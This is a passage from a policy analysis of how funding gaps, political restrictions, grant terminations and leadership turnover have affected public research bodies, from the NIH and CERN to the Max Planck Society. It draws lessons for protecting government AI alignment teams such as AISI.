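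In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024), Tham, Staudt and colleagues linked university payment records to tax and earnings data to find out where people went. In laboratories with a single R01 grant, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the probability that a staff member would not be working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40%, which implies a rise from roughly 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the additional people not working in the country appeared to have left it for good and were 90% less likely to publish in any given year. The other half had stayed or come back. Students and postdoctoral researchers fared worst. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than colleagues from laboratories without a gap.

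So a late payment that barely shows in a laboratory's publications can end some of its junior members' research careers.

### A political limit on a subject

In 2001 the US government restricted research on a particular subject because many people objected to it, whereas the NIH delays had little to do with anyone's opinion of the research.

In 1998 a team in Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which come from embryos and can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines but not for making or studying new ones. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, so the policy was more restrictive than it sounded. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines, as long as they kept that work physically and organisationally separate from anything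 the federal government funded.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how the field would have grown without the policy by comparing it with RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. RNA interference was also a 1998 breakthrough in cell biology with American pioneers, and its methods were different enough that stem cell researchers could not easily switch to it. The economists counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and about 50 on RNA interference. They then measured how far American researchers had fallen behind foreign ones in stem cell research, compared with RNA interference. This accounts for the general spread of science to other countries.

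The last column below assumes, for simplicity, that the United States would otherwise have produced the same amount each year.

| Period | Shortfall in American output | Years of expected output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% | 0.5 |
| 2002–2003 | 59% | 1.2 |
| 2004–2007 | 29% | 1.2 |
| Whole period | | 2.9 |

By 2007, American output was statistically indistinguishable from what the comparison predicted. The field had returned to its normal rate of work, but on these assumptions it had lost almost three years' worth of research.

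Researchers at the 25 leading American universities accounted for much of the recovery. Their shortfall averaged about 33% and almost disappeared after 2003, while the shortfall at other American institutions averaged 46% and had not fully closed by 2007. Leading universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and by 2006 had about $50 million from donors, enough to help its scientists set up separate laboratories. Working with foreign colleagues also helped. Papers that Americans wrote with researchers abroad dropped in 2001 but were unaffected after that, whereas papers with only American authors fell much further.

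State governments also promised money, but it came too late to start the recovery. New Jersey was the first state to pay for research projects, in December 2005, when the recovery was already under way.

Much of the harm may have come from uncertainty. Output fell by half in 2001, even though Bush did not announce the policy until August and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. The NIH had invited applications in 2000, but the new administration put them on hold while it reviewed the subject. Furman and colleagues could not separate the effect of that wait from that of the rules that followed.

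An alternative comparison used research on animal and adult stem cells. In this comparison, the American shortfall was clear only in 2002 and 2003, probably because some scientists had moved into animal and adult stem cell research. These scientists were still doing research, but no longer on the problem they had thought most promising.

### The grant terminations of 2025

The stem cell policy left existing awards alone, whereas in 2025 the second Trump administration ended grants that were already under way. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, found that the NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, or a little over $1 million per grant. Early-career researchers bore a disproportionate share. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) counts more than 5,000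 grants terminated or suspended in the financial year.

*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields outside medicine, ended more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion. Most of the grants concerned diversity, equity and inclusion. GenderMag, a project that lost its funding, studied how software can work less well for some users because of gender. The paper reports that some researchers in the field changed subject to keep supporting their students. A Google Scholar count of software engineering publications on diversity fell by about 10% between 2024 and 2025, though such counts are rough.

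It is too early to measure the long-term effect on careers or discoveries, and many studies so far rely on what scientists say about their own prospects. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), 89% of respondents said that delayed funding had affected their future careers, but nearly 57% reported no clear effect on their current careers from delays to a major NASA grant programme. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have worried about their futures anyway.

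*Science under Threat?* (2026) has a stronger design. In early 2025, NSF staff searched active grants for words related to topics such as gender, race and the environment. The study tracked flagged words in economists' working papers, whose content the government does not control. American economists used them less, even in papers that acknowledged no federal money, which suggests that they censored themselves and were not simply responding to lost grants. However, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the study classified authors only by their own university. The study also found no fall in total output specific to the researchers most exposed to federal funding. Economists can often keep working with a computer and existing data, so they are probably a poor guide to how a biology laboratory would cope.

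Some grants survived in an altered form. *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examined awards that kept their money after the NIH's reviews but that the government stopped counting as minority health research. The NIH assigns these categories based on a grant's text, so new wording could change the category even if the scientists did much the same work. The budget would not show whether they had also dropped a research question.

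In May 2026, Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* described the empty laboratory of a 60-year-old computational biologist at Harvard, who estimated that losing funding had set the work back a decade. The biologist hoped someone younger would take over, but Harvard had frozen hiring.

Courts blocked many of the administration's changes, and Congress largely refused its proposed cuts for 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, nevertheless found that researchers and businesses could not commit to long-term projects, partly because the president had again requested deep cuts for 2027, including a 55% cut to the NSF's budget. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of the NIH's institutes, told Texas Public Radio (2026) that the NIH was also making fewer grants, with more money over more years. This gives scientists who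 win a grant more security, but some who would have won one under the old system now miss out.

### Longer and more forgiving support

If interruptions harm research, long and secure funding should help it, and one well-known study found that it does. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists with NIH grants to investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity. HHMI appoints people and lets them change direction. At the time, its appointments lasted five years, the first review was fairly lenient, and scientists who failed a later review got money to wind down gradually. The NIH funds defined projects, expects particular results and is much less forgiving at renewal.

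HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing exceptionally well, so they might have outperformed their peers on any kind of grant. To account for this, the economists compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They used each scientist's record to estimate the probability of an HHMI appointment, and gave more weight to the unappointed scientists who most resembled the appointed ones. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

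HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than their least successful earlier work, and their topics changed more. This is what one would expect of researchers who were free to take risks.

The weighting can adjust only for what appears in a scientist's record. If HHMI's judges saw promise in interviews that publication lists did not show, some of the apparent benefit came from their skill in choosing. HHMI gave its investigators time, prestige and generous budgets, and the study cannot separate their effects. A government that gave a team five years of money but still demanded quarterly results would copy only part of the programme.

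Tolerance of failure matters for alignment research because negative results can be valuable, and scientists facing strict funding renewals have good reason to avoid work that might produce them.

### When officials change

A research team can keep its funding and still lose the managers who protected the team. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) covers the careers of about 3.5 million American civil servants between 1988 and 2011, excluding the defence departments and political appointees. It compares departures in a president's first year with departures in other years, allowing for age, occupation, agency and the local job market.

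Among the roughly 7,000 senior career executives, the departure rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3% in a new president's first year, or about 110 more departures. Professional staff just below them became slightly less likely to leave, perhaps because their superiors' departures opened up promotions. Most government researchers work at that level or lower, so a normal change of president probably doesn't drive many of them out directly.

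The effect was larger where an agency's mission clashed with the president's politics. Bolton and colleagues estimated that about 20% of senior executives would leave over three years if their agency was a high priority for the president and there was no political clash or change of administration. The figure rose to about 26% for a low-priority agency that clashed with a new president. Clashes caused additional departures mainly in the first three years of a presidency.

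Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations and found no political cycle in civil service departures. This conflicts less than it seems to with the result from Bolton and colleagues, because the cycle they found was concentrated in a small group at the top. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu also looked at officials who stayed. When a presidential election left procurement officers politically at odds with the new president, the cost overruns on their contracts were about 8% larger than the average overrun. The economists attributed this effect, which would not show up in a count of departures, to lower morale.

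In Brazil, a new mayor's party can replace far more people. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) used a regression discontinuity design to compare towns where a challenger's party narrowly won with towns where it narrowly lost. The winner of a very close election is almost a matter of chance, so the two sets of towns should otherwise be alike. Where the party changed, new people arrived at every level and across several public services. The share of new municipal employees was 11 percentage points higher (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*).

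Test scores in municipal schools were then 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. That would move a pupil from the middle of the national ranking to about the 47th or 48th percentile, a small effect for one child but a serious one across a whole town. Schools outside the mayor's control in the same towns showed no effect. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

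The unaffected schools are the most useful part of the study for this question because they went through the same election and had the same local economy, but the new mayor could not replace their staff. This is good evidence that insulation can protect a service from political turnover, at least where the main threat is that politicians will hand out its jobs. It is weaker evidence about a research institute whose staff keep their jobs but receive a new remit.

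### How well the results carry over to alignment teams

Like Tham's single-grant laboratory, an alignment team in a government institute is small and depends largely on one budget. If a team of eight lost funding for a few months and responded as postdoctoral researchers in those laboratories did, a year later it would have about one fewer person (13% of eight) than if the money had come on time. If a new president's first year affected the team as it affects senior executives, it would add about 0.13 departures, or one for every eight such teams. The measures differ, since one counts people on grant payrolls and the other counts people leaving government, but the funding gap looks much more dangerous than the election.

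The loss of staff would probably be worse in alignment than in biology. When a grant is late, a postdoctoral biologist has few better-paid offers, while an experienced alignment researcher may have several from AI companies and can leave before finding out whether the money will come.

Many of the biologists who left the American workforce almost stopped publishing, but an alignment researcher who moves to a company or a nonprofit can often continue with the same problem, as some of AISI's team did at Resolution. The field may then lose little, while the government loses its own ability to judge whether a developer's safety claims are sound. A company may also keep the results to itself or want the researcher to work on its next product.

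The stem cell case is the closest match for a situation in which a minister rules alignment out of an institute's remit. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around a restriction most successfully when their field was exciting, other money was available and they disagreed with the reasons for the policy. All of this would probably apply to alignment. Private money is also easier to find at the start than it was for stem cells. Resolution's base grant of $108 million is more than twice what Harvard's stem cell institute had from donors two years after it opened, and the Alignment Project's funders already include foreign governments and charities. A recovery might well begin in less than the three years it took in stem cells.

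The benefits would be uneven, however. Well-known researchers with contacts at foundations would find new funders quickly. A mathematician at an ordinary university who had just moved into alignment on a government grant would have less chance, and could easily go back to mathematics. The Alignment Project was set up to attract such people. Private donors rescued stem cell research at Harvard much more completely than elsewhere, and there is no obvious reason they would spread their money more evenly in alignment.

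Theoretical alignment work should be fairly easy to restart. There are no animals or cell cultures to keep alive, and a theorist can think through a proof during a gap in funding. Open publication also helps, because a new team can start from the old team's papers, though it won't have a record of unpublished failed attempts.

Experiments on advanced models are more vulnerable to interruption. With enough money, a university could build a second stem cell laboratory, but a team that leaves government cannot simply buy access to the internals of a company's newest model. It might have to use models whose internals anyone can download, as American biologists had to use the approved cell lines, and those models may differ from the most capable systems in important ways. Computing time is easier to buy, although a team that loses its place in a queue may have to repeat an experiment on a newer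 model. Even if the research recovered as quickly as the stem cell field did, it would miss several model generations.

Publications would be a poor way to detect the effects of an interruption early. Tham found that a laboratory's spending could almost stop without a visible change in its papers, and economists changed their wording in 2025 without reducing their output. An alignment team under a hostile minister might continue the same project but describe it as cybersecurity. Another team might keep the word "alignment" in its titles while moving to short evaluations. To tell these cases apart, somebody would have to check what the researchers were working on and how they were using their computing time.

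Late payments caused little disruption at the laboratories with several grants, which supports having more than one funder. These laboratories were also larger and perhaps better run, so having other grants may be only part of the reason. A reserve could provide some of the same protection. If each member of an eight-person team costs £150,000 a year, paying everyone through a six-month gap would take £600,000, or 1% of the £60 million a year that DSIT planned for AISI in 2025. The reserve would protect a team from a late budget, but a minister who wanted the research to stop could block its use.

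## How long-lived public research bodies kept or lost their agendas

Some public research bodies have outlasted ministers who disliked their findings or cared little about their work, while others that looked just as safe closed within a year. The histories of older bodies in physics, biology and measurement show which protections hold when a politician tests them.

### A battery additive and the National Bureau of Standards

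The National Bureau of Standards, the American measurement laboratory that became NIST in 1988, began testing additives for car batteries in the early 1920s and concluded that they did not work. In the late 1940s a California businessman, Jess Ritchie, started selling a new one called AD-X2. It was mainly Epsom salts and Glauber's salt, which the Bureau's scientists already knew did not help batteries. They still tested it several times, once with Ritchie's cooperation, and found no effect. Many customers were convinced it worked, probably because the instructions also told them to clean the battery, top it up and recharge it slowly, which can revive a battery without any additive.

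Sinclair Weeks became commerce secretary in January 1953, which put him in charge of the Bureau. He had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Martin (2025), a historian of science, recounts that Weeks got the postmaster general to suspend an order barring Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. In late March, Weeks's department told the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained that the Bureau had ignored "the play of the market place", and he thought a new secretary was entitled to choose new agency heads.

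The American Physical Society and other scientific bodies organised protests, and some 300 newspapers ran a column attacking the dismissal. Nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, according to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*. The Bureau's visiting committee, a group of outside experts that Congress had set up to oversee it, demanded Astin's return. Its members had not been sure that Astin was the right director, but they united behind him once the Bureau's independence was at stake. On 17 April, less than four weeks after the demand for Astin's resignation, Weeks agreed to let him stay while the National Academy of Sciences investigated. Weeks made the reinstatement permanent in August, and Astin ran the Bureau until 1969.

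The staff had unusual bargaining power. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957*, an official history, shows that 83% of the $47.5 million the Bureau spent in the 1953 financial year funded work for the armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission. A mass resignation would have disrupted weapons projects during the Korean War. An alignment team has much less bargaining power if its departure would inconvenience nobody outside its field for several years.

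Scientists did not win the public argument about AD-X2 itself. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) reported that the Academy's committee called the Bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that the additive was "without merit". But at about the same time, the Post Office dropped its fraud order, partly because a Senate committee still considered the question open. Ritchie promised to keep selling the additive. A second committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, recommended that the commerce secretary take over policy on testing commercial products and leave only the technical side to the director. That would spare future directors the same fight but take away some of their control over what the Bureau tested.

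Support from scientists had not been enough to save Astin's predecessor, the physicist Edward Condon. In 1948 a congressional subcommittee hunting for communists called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", on flimsy evidence. About 150 leading scientists, including eight Nobel laureates, attended a dinner in his honour, and both the Commerce Department and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him. But the accusations resumed, the department dismissed several staff on security grounds, and some promising candidates decided not to apply. Condon resigned in 1951, giving money as the reason, though many colleagues thought he wanted to spare the Bureau. Weeks could end the Astin affair by reversing a single decision, but no one person could call off the campaign against Condon, which several members of Congress had kept going for years.

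The Bureau's reputation did not protect its budget either. For the financial year that began in July 1953, Congress cut its direct funding by 23%, to $5.7 million. Members had noticed how much the Bureau earned from the armed forces, and one argued that if Congress refused it money, the Navy would come up with a project to fill the gap. But the Navy wanted weapons, and that work was drawing staff away from measurement research. In September 1953 the Bureau transferred its weapons divisions, with about 2,000 people, to the Defense Department. Its direct funding recovered to $8.4 million by 1957, and a 1956 law let it keep the fees it earned from calibrating instruments and selling standard samples. By then the Bureau was much smaller, but it was better able to pursue its original research agenda.

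### Two particle colliders

In the 1980s, American and European physicists wanted a machine powerful enough to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. The United States approved the Superconducting Super Collider in 1987 and began building it in Texas. Its European rival was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, a laboratory near Geneva that European governments had set up by treaty in 1954. *Tunnel Visions*, a history by Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, is the main source on why only one of the two projects succeeded. *How much is too much?* (Ge and Lu, 2026) compares their costs relative to the economies that paid for them.

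| | Super Collider | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Site | New laboratory in Texas | Existing 27-kilometre tunnel |
| Design energy (trillion electronvolts) | 40 | 14 |
| Early cost estimate | About $4.4 billion | 2.8 billion Swiss francs (1996) |
| Later cost | Nearly $11 billion (1993) | Over 4.3 billion Swiss francs (2009) |
| Approved budget as a share of GDP | 0.09% (United States) | 0.027% (member states) |
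| Control of the money | Congress, every year | Council of member states, within a long-term plan |
| Outcome | Cancelled in October 1993 | First beam in 2008; Higgs boson found in 2012 |

The Super Collider needed new money from Congress every year. The House of Representatives voted to end it in June 1992, but the Senate restored its funding. In October 1993 the House voted against it again, and Congress cancelled the project after more than $2 billion had been spent. Hardly anyone disputed the science, but many new members had campaigned to cut spending. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), written within days of the decision, records that 81 of the 113 first-term members who took part voted against the project, many of them after such campaigns. A project with a 90% chance of winning each vote has only a 35% chance of winning ten in a row.

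CERN's member states pay subscriptions to the laboratory as a whole, and their representatives on its Council settle the budget, usually by consensus, so no national parliament voted each year on whether to continue the Large Hadron Collider. Riordan and colleagues think this largely insulated the laboratory's leaders from political fights inside any one country. A member can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983. Austria's science minister announced in 2009 that the country would withdraw, but the chancellor overruled the decision within two weeks. Austria paid only about 2% of the budget, so its departure would not have stopped the collider.

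In June 1994, 17 of CERN's 19 member states voted for the LHC, but two large members, Germany and Britain, blocked it. Evans (2011), in *The Large Hadron Collider*, recalls that the two had already secured a rule giving more weight to the biggest contributors. They wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more. The Council approved the project that December, after the hosts had agreed, and CERN (1994) called the decision a "20-year commitment". Ordinary contributions would stay flat for three years and then rise by 1% a year. With the 2% annual inflation the Council assumed, they would be worth about 12% less in 2004 than in 1994.

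Even that agreement did not hold. In 1996 Germany announced that it would cut its subscription by 8% to 9% to ease the cost of reunification, and Britain demanded a similar cut, although its science minister had called the earlier terms "reasonable, fair and sustainable". CERN borrowed to fill the gap. A treaty and a 20-year promise failed to secure the money, but they kept the project going while its supporters looked for other funding.

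The LHC then had a cost crisis much like those that had damaged the Super Collider. In *The LHC Timeline* (2017), Luciano Maiani, CERN's head at the time, describes telling the member states in September 2001 that finishing the project would cost 850 million francs more than planned. The Dutch delegate asked him to resign. CERN appointed five task forces to find savings across the laboratory instead of putting the LHC to a vote, and it cut other research to pay for the project.

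CERN had already shut down its previous collider, which occupied the tunnel, in November 2000. Some physicists pleaded for another year because they had seen possible signs of the Higgs boson. Another year would have cost about 120 million francs in delays to the LHC, and the Council refused to pay. Later analysis weakened the evidence for the signal, and the decision was probably right. With this kind of insulation, politicians could not easily cancel a single project, so CERN's own managers had to decide which research to stop.

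The treaty explains only part of the difference. CERN reused a tunnel and an experienced team, whereas the Americans had to create a laboratory on an empty site, where physicists clashed with defence-industry engineers. One physicist, Lyn Evans, managed the LHC throughout. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* reports that the Super Collider never had a fully working cost-tracking system and that its first estimates left out about $1.1 billion, including $500 million for the detectors. CERN was not especially candid about costs either. Its former head recalls in AIP's *Christopher Llewellyn Smith* that an internal estimate of 2.8 billion francs had looked impossible to get approved, so the team redesigned parts of the machine and found arguments for presenting a figure of about 2.4 billion.

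Foreign money mattered too. The Americans designed the Super Collider before asking Japan to contribute. Llewellyn Smith says that when a senior scientist told Japan's prime minister that researchers would obviously not accept taking $2 billion from the science budget, the prime minister told him to consult them very slowly. CERN obtained contributions from Japan, Russia, India, Canada and the United States, which helped it build the full Large Hadron Collider in one stage.

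Expensive projects can survive annual votes. In June 1993 the same House of Representatives kept the International Space Station by a single vote. *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011) calls the station's scientific justification "rather weak", but the station supported jobs in far more places than the Super Collider did. CERN's Council might well have lost patience with a project as troubled as the Super Collider. Perhaps the safest conclusion is that CERN's arrangements could absorb a cost overrun of roughly 50% on a machine that, relative to the size of its members' economies, cost a third as much as the Super Collider.

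The search for the Higgs boson continued after the American project ended. More than 500 American physicists had signed up for the LHC by the time Llewellyn Smith went to Washington to ask for money. They had lost their own machine and years of work, but they could still pursue the same scientific question because another group of governments was building a machine they could use to answer it.

### The Laboratory of Molecular Biology

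The Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge has had less dramatic politics, and its research is closer in scale to alignment research than collider research is. In 1937 Max Perutz began trying to work out the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes British public money for medical research, took on the work in 1947. Perutz obtained the first rough structure in 1959, after 22 years, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1962, the year the present laboratory opened. In 1975 Richard Henderson and a colleague published a blurred electron microscope image of a membrane protein, but they did not have an atomic model of it until 1990.

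The Medical Research Council (MRC) has made long projects possible at its Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB) by giving the laboratory a block of core funding and letting its scientists divide it. A group leader did not need to win a new three-year grant to keep working on a hard problem. *LMB has been awarded £49m to study the human brain* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2012) puts the core grant at nearly £170 million over five years. Ministers decided how much the MRC received but, by a convention known as the Haldane principle, let researchers choose the projects.

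Despite its long funding, the laboratory goes through what one of its scientists calls "very extensive reviews every five years", in FEBS Network's *The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology (LMB)*. The review panels include independent scientists from Britain and abroad, and a specialist on a panel can tell a failure that taught something useful from five years of unproductive work. In its guidance, the MRC (2022) asks panels to judge both past and likely future work, and whether the institute meets "a substantial strategic and long-term need".

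The laboratory has faced indifferent governments more often than hostile ones. In October 2010 the new coalition government, which was about to abolish or merge many public bodies, kept the £4.6 billion science budget flat in cash for four years and gave the laboratory extra money. Inflation still reduced the science budget's value, but the cut was mild by that year's standards. By then the laboratory had won many Nobel Prizes and developed methods for making antibody drugs that earned the MRC large royalties. It had neither in the 1950s, when the MRC was paying Perutz to study a molecule with no obvious medical use.

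A more recent threat to long projects came from the MRC itself, not from a hostile minister. The council is replacing long-term funding for its units, which are smaller than the laboratory, with centres that each tackle a defined challenge. It funds a centre for seven years, and for up to seven more if the centre passes a review in its sixth year (MRC, 2020). Fourteen years would be extraordinarily long for an alignment team, but it would not have been enough for Perutz. Times Higher Education's *MRC unit closures a ‘disaster’ for curiosity-led research* (2025) reported that John Walker, who won a Nobel Prize for work at the laboratory, said planning research from the top in this way would be a "disaster" for curiosity-led science.

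A historical study by Luka Gebel and colleagues, described in ResponseSource's *The success of research-intensive institutions depends on more than funding*, concluded that a clear management strategy was critical to the laboratory's success. Funding alone does not explain that success, since many laboratories with secure budgets have produced little.

### The Max Planck Society

Germany's Max Planck Society runs more than 80 institutes, in subjects from astrophysics to law. It is legally a private association, although governments supply most of its money. Its scientists and senate choose the institutes' directors, who decide what to study and usually stay until they retire. The German constitution of 1949 protects freedom of research, so a court would probably overturn a minister's order to a director to drop a subject.

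Germany's 1919 constitution also declared science free and promised it the state's protection. The Max Planck Society's predecessor, the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, was likewise a private association with eminent scientists and its own senate. Yet after the Nazis took power in 1933, the society complied with the new racial laws, and over the following years it drove out about a hundred scientists, most of them because they were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Legal freedom protects research only while courts can enforce it and the government obeys them, as is the case in present-day Germany, Britain and the other countries with AI institutes.

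Freedom to choose a research subject does not guarantee funding for it. The federal government provides roughly half of the society's core budget, and the 16 states together provide roughly the other half. A research pact that took effect in 2006 raised the budgets of the main German research organisations by 3% a year. In 2019, ministers agreed to continue the 3% rises for another decade, as Akst reported in *Germany Announces Continued Increases to Research Funding*. KPMG Law's *Pact for Research and Innovation* puts the total at about €120 billion by 2030, shared by the German Research Foundation and four research organisations, each of which had to agree targets with the governments.

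The pact has continued under four chancellors from two parties. A new federal government cannot rewrite it alone, and the states have different coalitions and hold elections at different times, so a single election is unlikely to turn all the funders against research at once. But parliaments still have to approve the money in each budget, and the pact does not fully protect against inflation. German prices rose by about 13% over 2022 and 2023, so two increases of 3% left budgets worth about 6% less. In April 2025, the society asked the incoming federal government to guarantee reliable funding and protect researchers' autonomy, according to UKRAINET's *Max Planck Society puts forward a 10-point plan* (2025). It evidently did not think the constitution and the pact had permanently secured them.

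The Max Planck Society also ends lines of research on its own initiative. Outside scientists review each institute every few years, and when a director retires, the society may choose a successor in a different field. In 2007 it turned its institute for history in Göttingen into one for the study of religious and ethnic diversity. The organisation and most of its money remained, but historians lost an institute, although no politician had asked for the change.

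### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to give its committees independent advice on science and technology. The office is a useful test of legal protection, although it did not carry out long experiments. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its governing board, and outside experts reviewed its drafts. On paper it was better protected from partisan attack than any of today's AI institutes.

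In November 1994 the Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year and had fewer than 200 staff. Some Republicans thought it was biased, partly because it had criticised President Reagan's plans for missile defence. Members of both parties also complained that its reports often arrived too late to affect a bill. The House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget included only enough money to close the office, which shut in September 1995.

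Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 but never repealed the statute that created it. American law separates authorisation, which permits a programme to exist and receive funds, from appropriation, which supplies the money, so the office has kept its legal existence and remit for more than 30 years without any staff. Its reports are still available, but the people who wrote them dispersed. Congress's audit office began producing occasional technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger team for them in 2019, so the function partly returned after a long gap and with different people.

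The office was vulnerable because nearly all its users worked in one building. A committee that lost the office's advice could ask a university, a lobbyist or its own staff instead, and if the new advice was worse, that would be hard to prove. The Bureau of Standards, by contrast, calibrated instruments for factories, laboratories and the armed forces, and many of them would have noticed within weeks if it had stopped.

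### Which protections worked more than once

| Protection | Where it helped | Where it failed or did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent funders | CERN; Max Planck Society | Bureau of Standards, whose military income gave Congress a reason to cut |
| Treaty, constitution or statute | CERN; Max Planck Society | Kaiser Wilhelm Society, 1933; Office of Technology Assessment |
| Professional reputation and organised protest | Bureau of Standards under Astin | Bureau of Standards under Condon |
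| Useful services to many users | Bureau of Standards | Bureau of Standards, when military work crowded out research |
| Review by outside scientists | Bureau of Standards; Laboratory of Molecular Biology; Max Planck Society | Office of Technology Assessment |
| Physical assets | CERN | Super Collider |
| A scientific body that divides a block of money | CERN; Laboratory of Molecular Biology; Max Planck Society | Kaiser Wilhelm Society, 1933 |

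In democratic countries, the arrangement with the best record is a body between ministers and researchers that receives a block of funding and decides how to divide it. This makes it hard for politicians to punish a particular project. A minister who wanted to save £1 million by closing one group at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology would have had to cut the MRC's overall budget and hope that its scientists picked the same group. The Super Collider and the Office of Technology Assessment lacked this protection because each was a separate budget item that Congress could remove. AISI and CAISI are nearly as exposed because they are parts of departments.

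Block funding protects a field better than it protects any particular project. CERN, the MRC and the Max Planck Society have all ended research that the researchers wanted to continue. An alignment team in such a body would depend on what other scientists thought of its work. That is probably safer than depending on a minister, but a new field with few established results could easily lose out to older ones.

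Outside review helped research bodies keep their agendas when the reviewers had influence over funding or a specific dispute. The experts who read the Office of Technology Assessment's drafts could improve its reports but had no say in its budget. The National Academy of Sciences could help save Astin's job because Weeks had agreed to wait for its findings.

Having several funders helped CERN and the Max Planck Society because the funders were paying for the same research. The Bureau of Standards also had plenty of outside money, but it was for different work, and Congress treated that money as a substitute for its own support. AISI could face the same problem if companies and charities pay for alignment research, because a finance minister may reasonably ask why the government should pay too.

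Physical assets protect a research agenda less than they seem to. Congress cancelled the Super Collider after about 23 kilometres of tunnel had been dug. CERN's tunnel, which dates from the 1980s and is still in use, helped because it was finished and reduced the cost of the next machine. Alignment researchers have little equivalent, because their main equipment is computing hardware, which loses much of its value within a few years.

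The Bureau of Standards had had 52 years to build its reputation when Weeks tried to remove its director, and engineers all over the country had relied on its measurements. AISI has earned attention unusually quickly, but mainly for its evaluations. If a minister dismissed its leaders, its defenders would probably talk about cyber-attacks and dangerous models, and they might save the institute without knowing that it had an alignment team.

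### Biased samples, private rivals and urgency

Luck can look like good design when we study only famous research bodies that survived. If 1,000 laboratories each had a 5% chance of closing every year, whatever their rules, about 77 would still be open after 50 years. A historian could find something to admire in how each of those 77 was run, even though their rules had no effect on their survival.

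Comparing the survivors with bodies that failed reduces this problem. The Bureau of Standards lost one director to politics but kept the next. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society had much of the formal independence that the Max Planck Society has now. Such comparisons are good evidence that a statute, a private legal form or eminent supporters cannot guarantee survival, but weaker evidence that any particular protection causes it. Germany's main parties all support science, which may explain both why they signed a long pact and why they have kept to it. CERN's success with the LHC also depended partly on the failure of the American Super Collider, so the two colliders are not independent cases. Llewellyn Smith expected the LHC proposal to fail if the Super Collider went ahead.

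Another objection is that these bodies had no private rivals like today's AI companies. No company was building a collider to find the Higgs boson, and Perutz's group in the 1950s did not have to compete with biotechnology firms for staff. A particle physicist who disliked the politics at CERN could move to a university, but not to a company offering several times the pay for similar work. None of the protections these bodies had would stop an alignment researcher from accepting such an offer.

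The Bureau of Standards is a partial exception. In the early 1950s it was under pressure both from American industry, which was hiring 5,000 to 7,000 new scientists a year and still could not find enough, and from the Korean War. The war brought it more money than ever, but the Bureau nearly lost its purpose as urgent military projects took over its space and staff and secrecy rules made it a worse place for open research. Kelly's committee called the decline of its basic programmes since 1950 "tragic".

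The remedy was to move most of the Bureau's urgent work elsewhere, which left a smaller organisation with a clearer job. Britain could do something similar by giving more operational work to the new National Agentic Security Unit and leaving the longer-term problems to AISI's researchers. But AISI would then lose some of the services ministers value. The Bureau could withstand a similar loss because industry still needed its measurements, whereas few people outside AI companies have an immediate use for research such as a theorem about debate.

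The older histories are least helpful on how quickly research needs to be done. The American physicists who lost the Super Collider in 1993 could join another project and wait the 19 years until CERN found the Higgs boson, because the particle's properties would not change in the meantime.

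## What laws and budget rules can commit a government to

A minister who sets up an alignment team can personally protect it only while in office. To protect it for longer, the minister has to make it difficult for a successor to stop the work, usually through a law, a contract or a multi-year budget. Governments do this less often than researchers would like, and lack of foresight is only part of the reason.

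### Why governments tie their own hands, and why they often don't

Economists call a promise a credible commitment when people believe it because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Central banks are the usual example. A government that controls interest rates has a reason to cut them before an election, and lenders know this, so many governments have given the decision to a bank whose managers they cannot easily dismiss. A researcher thinking of leaving a company for a five-year government project has a similar worry, because even if the current minister is sincere, someone else will probably be minister by the third year.

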